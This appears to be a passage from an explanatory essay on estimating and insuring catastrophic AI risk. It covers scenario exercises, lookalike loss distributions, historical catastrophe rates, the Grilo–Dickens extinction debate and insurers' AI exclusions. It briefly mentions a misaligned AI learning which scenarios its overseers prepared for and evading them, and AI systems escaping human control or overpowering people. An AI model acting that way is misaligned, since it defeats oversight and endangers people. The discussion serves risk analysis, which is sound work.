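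The terrorism exercise is a precedent for only half of the proposal, because insurers are asked to estimate losses but not probabilities. An insurer knows what it has insured near that corner in Atlanta and can work out what a given bomb would cost, but it has no similar basis for estimating how often such bombs go off. Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to price but less likely to happen exactly as written. The underwriters need the probability of all the attacks that resemble the scenario, so someone has to decide which attacks those are.

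People will fail to imagine some events, however many scenarios they write. They tend to think of disasters that resemble familiar ones. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that people who have done a lot of this work may become overconfident that little is left to imagine. They also point out that a misaligned AI system could learn which scenarios its overseers had prepared for and do something else, which is a reason to keep some scenarios secret.

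The scenarios may be more useful for prevention than for estimating probabilities. In the subway example, a developer could watch for requests to design toxic molecules, and the authorities could check laboratories for the ingredients. Both precautions would be sensible across a wide range of risk estimates.

### Borrowing a distribution from another technology

An analyst with no AI losses to study could start from the record of a similar technology. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls the result a "lookalike" distribution. To allow for failures that the older technology didn't have, the analyst adds a small probability ε of a loss from a heavy-tailed distribution:

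P(AI loss > x) = (1 − ε) × P(old loss > x) + ε × P(extreme loss > x)

Perrier illustrates this with an imaginary company that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. When AI does the picking, the average time falls from 10 units to 8, but there is a 2% chance of a delay drawn from a power law. In one simulation, using AI for all three tasks reduced the chance that the total exceeded 30 units from 17% to 5%, but raised the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63. In a second simulation that linked the tasks differently, AI made the average outcome worse as well.

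Perrier assumes a heavy tail, so these results aren't evidence that AI harm has one. Experts choose both ε and the shape parameter ξ of the extreme losses. Perrier suggests refitting the distribution as data on the AI system arrive and using a goodness-of-fit test to check whether it still fits the data.

That would work well for ordinary outcomes, because a few hundred picking times would show whether the average had fallen to 8. The extreme part is much harder to check. With ε at 2%, a thousand runs produce about 20 extreme delays. If the best estimate of ξ from those 20 is 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about −0.16 to 1.16, so the tail could have an endpoint or an infinite mean. A goodness-of-fit test on all the data is even less informative. Only 2% of outcomes come from the extreme part, so a wrong ξ can change the cumulative distribution by at most two percentage points, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov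 test needs about 4,600 observations to detect a gap of that size.

A warehouse could collect 4,600 picking times in a few days, but catastrophes are much rarer. If ε were 1 in 100,000, 10,000 uses without a catastrophe would only show that ε is probably below 0.03%, which is 30 times higher. The analyst could instead test the method on older technologies. For example, the analyst could borrow a distribution for early nuclear accidents from coal plants or chemical works, thicken the tail using only what experts believed at the time, and compare it with the accidents that followed. A good match for several technologies would be a reason to trust the method, though it would not show that AI resembles any of them.

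### What past catastrophes imply about extinction

Skilled forecasters usually distrust detailed stories and start with how often similar things have happened. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt does this for disasters of all kinds in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. Since 1500, 11 events have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, or about one every 50 years. The probability of a catastrophe that kills at least a share r of humanity is roughly proportional to 1/r, which is a power law with α of about 1. A catastrophe that kills at least 10% therefore happens about once in 500 years.

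All 11 were wars, famines or epidemics. People invented many technologies over those centuries, and none of them directly caused a catastrophe of this size. Steinhardt therefore argues that a new technology is not enough by itself to raise the risk far above the historical rate. A technology deserves more concern if it shares traits with the things that did cause catastrophes, such as germs, which copy themselves, or groups of people who coordinate to seize land and power. AI has several of these traits, since it can copy itself and adapt quickly, and it may learn to coordinate and seek power.

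If the 1/r pattern continued to 100%, the annual probability of extinction would be about 0.02%, and humanity would last 5,000 years on average. Our species has already lasted about 300,000 years. If that survival counts as evidence, the curve for the traditional causes must fall below the 1/r pattern somewhere before extinction.

Vasco Grilo and Michael Dickens, who both write about catastrophic risks, disagree about whether records like these can help estimate the risk of extinction from AI. Grilo fitted a power law to predictions of small AI catastrophes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The fit, extended to the whole population, gave a 0.004% chance that an AI malfunction causes human extinction by 2100. Dickens roughly guessed a 30% chance that AI causes extinction, and perhaps a 20% chance that superintelligent AI arrives within ten years.

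Grilo combined Dickens's numbers into a 6% chance of extinction within ten years and tested it against the record of wars. The power laws fitted to deaths in battle have an average α of 1.6, so a war ten times as deadly is about 40 times rarer. If AI catastrophes followed the same pattern, a 6% chance of extinction would imply a 239% chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity, which is impossible.

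Dickens accepted the arithmetic but rejected the power law. In the scenario he considered most likely, a superintelligent AI kills either everyone or no one, so small disasters and extinction do not lie on the same curve. He thought power laws suit mixtures of many kinds of event, such as deaths from all causes. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity within ten years at roughly 1 in 1,000.

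The best argument for Grilo's side is that Dickens's view requires nearly all the probability of losing a tenth or more of the population to come from total extinction, since anything that kills everyone also kills at least a tenth. Records of wars and epidemics show no such pattern. Grilo adds that a power law probably exaggerates the risk of extinction, because it makes a step from 8 billion deaths to 16 billion as likely as one from 4 billion to 8 billion. In the record of wars, the largest death tolls are rarer than a power law predicts.

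Steinhardt's analysis of why species die out gives some support to Dickens's view. A new predator rarely wipes out its prey, because it starves when the prey becomes scarce. Humans were an exception because they could live on many other foods. About 34% of mammal species disappeared between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with about 4% expected at the normal rate, and humans were probably a major cause, along with changes in climate. An AI system that could overpower people and did not need them would also be free of the limit that dependence on prey puts on most predators. This makes an all-or-nothing outcome more plausible, but it doesn't show how likely such a system is.

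Dickens also argued that Grilo's estimate would hardly matter even if his model were probably right. Suppose we are 99% confident in the power law and give 1% to a model in which the chance of extinction is 30%. The overall probability is then

0.99 × 0.004% + 0.01 × 30% ≈ 0.3%

This is about 76 times Grilo's figure, and almost all of it comes from the model we think is probably wrong. Uncertainty about α has a similar effect within the power law. If α is 1.6, an event a thousand times as deadly is about 63,000 times rarer. If α is equally likely to be 1.2 or 2.0, such an event is only about 8,000 times rarer.

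The arithmetic is correct, but the 1% and the 30% are both judgements. Someone who gave the all-or-nothing model a weight of 1 in 100,000 would add 0.0003 percentage points to Grilo's estimate. That estimate also depends on judgement, since Grilo fitted it to forecasts rather than events. More data on small disasters would not settle which weight is right, because in Dickens's model the record of small disasters could look the same whether the chance of extinction was 30% or zero. Better evidence would have to concern the disputed mechanism, for example whether AI systems try to escape human control and how far they get.

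### What insurers will cover

Insurers can't wait for this dispute to end, so they limit what they promise to pay. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using what insurers had made public by May 2026. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a broader exclusion that applies to policies for company directors and professional errors.

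Some specialist firms sell AI cover, with limits such as $25 million or $50 million. Insurers had taken a visible position on some combinations of threat and product. They claimed to cover about 53% of these, excluded 20% and were unclear about the rest. Leung and colleagues warn that these figures describe marketing and published wording, and that insurers might pay in fewer cases.

One of their six conditions for a risk to be insurable is that the possible loss has a maximum. They think losses from a chatbot's false statements meet this condition, because the contract or the limit on claims caps the loss. The failure of an AI model that thousands of companies share does not meet it, because the number of possible claims keeps growing. Those claims would also arrive together, and they found no product that protects insurers against that accumulation.

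For larger disasters, Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover up to about $50 billion and "virtually none" above it. The $50 billion figure is a rule of thumb rather than a measured limit. For comparison, they put American losses from the 11 September 2001 attacks at about $150 billion in today's money and from COVID-19 at about $20 trillion.

A policy limit caps the insurer's loss, but the harm can exceed it. Suppose an AI agent does $2 billion of damage, and the company responsible has $300 million in assets and a policy with a $50 million limit. The insurer pays $50 million, the company pays $300 million and goes bankrupt, and the remaining $1.65 billion falls on the victims or on taxpayers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that such a company has less reason to be careful because bankruptcy caps its losses. He adds that policies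 typically exclude catastrophic risks.

Insurers can also make a disaster worse by withdrawing cover after it. After the September 11 attacks, they began to exclude terrorism from their policies. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans, and according to Trout and colleagues, flights and major construction projects stopped until the government intervened.

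In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act divides the cost of a nuclear accident in advance. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage, and the nuclear industry as a whole covers about the next $13 billion. The government is responsible for the rest, which would be more than $86 billion for an accident that did $100 billion of damage.
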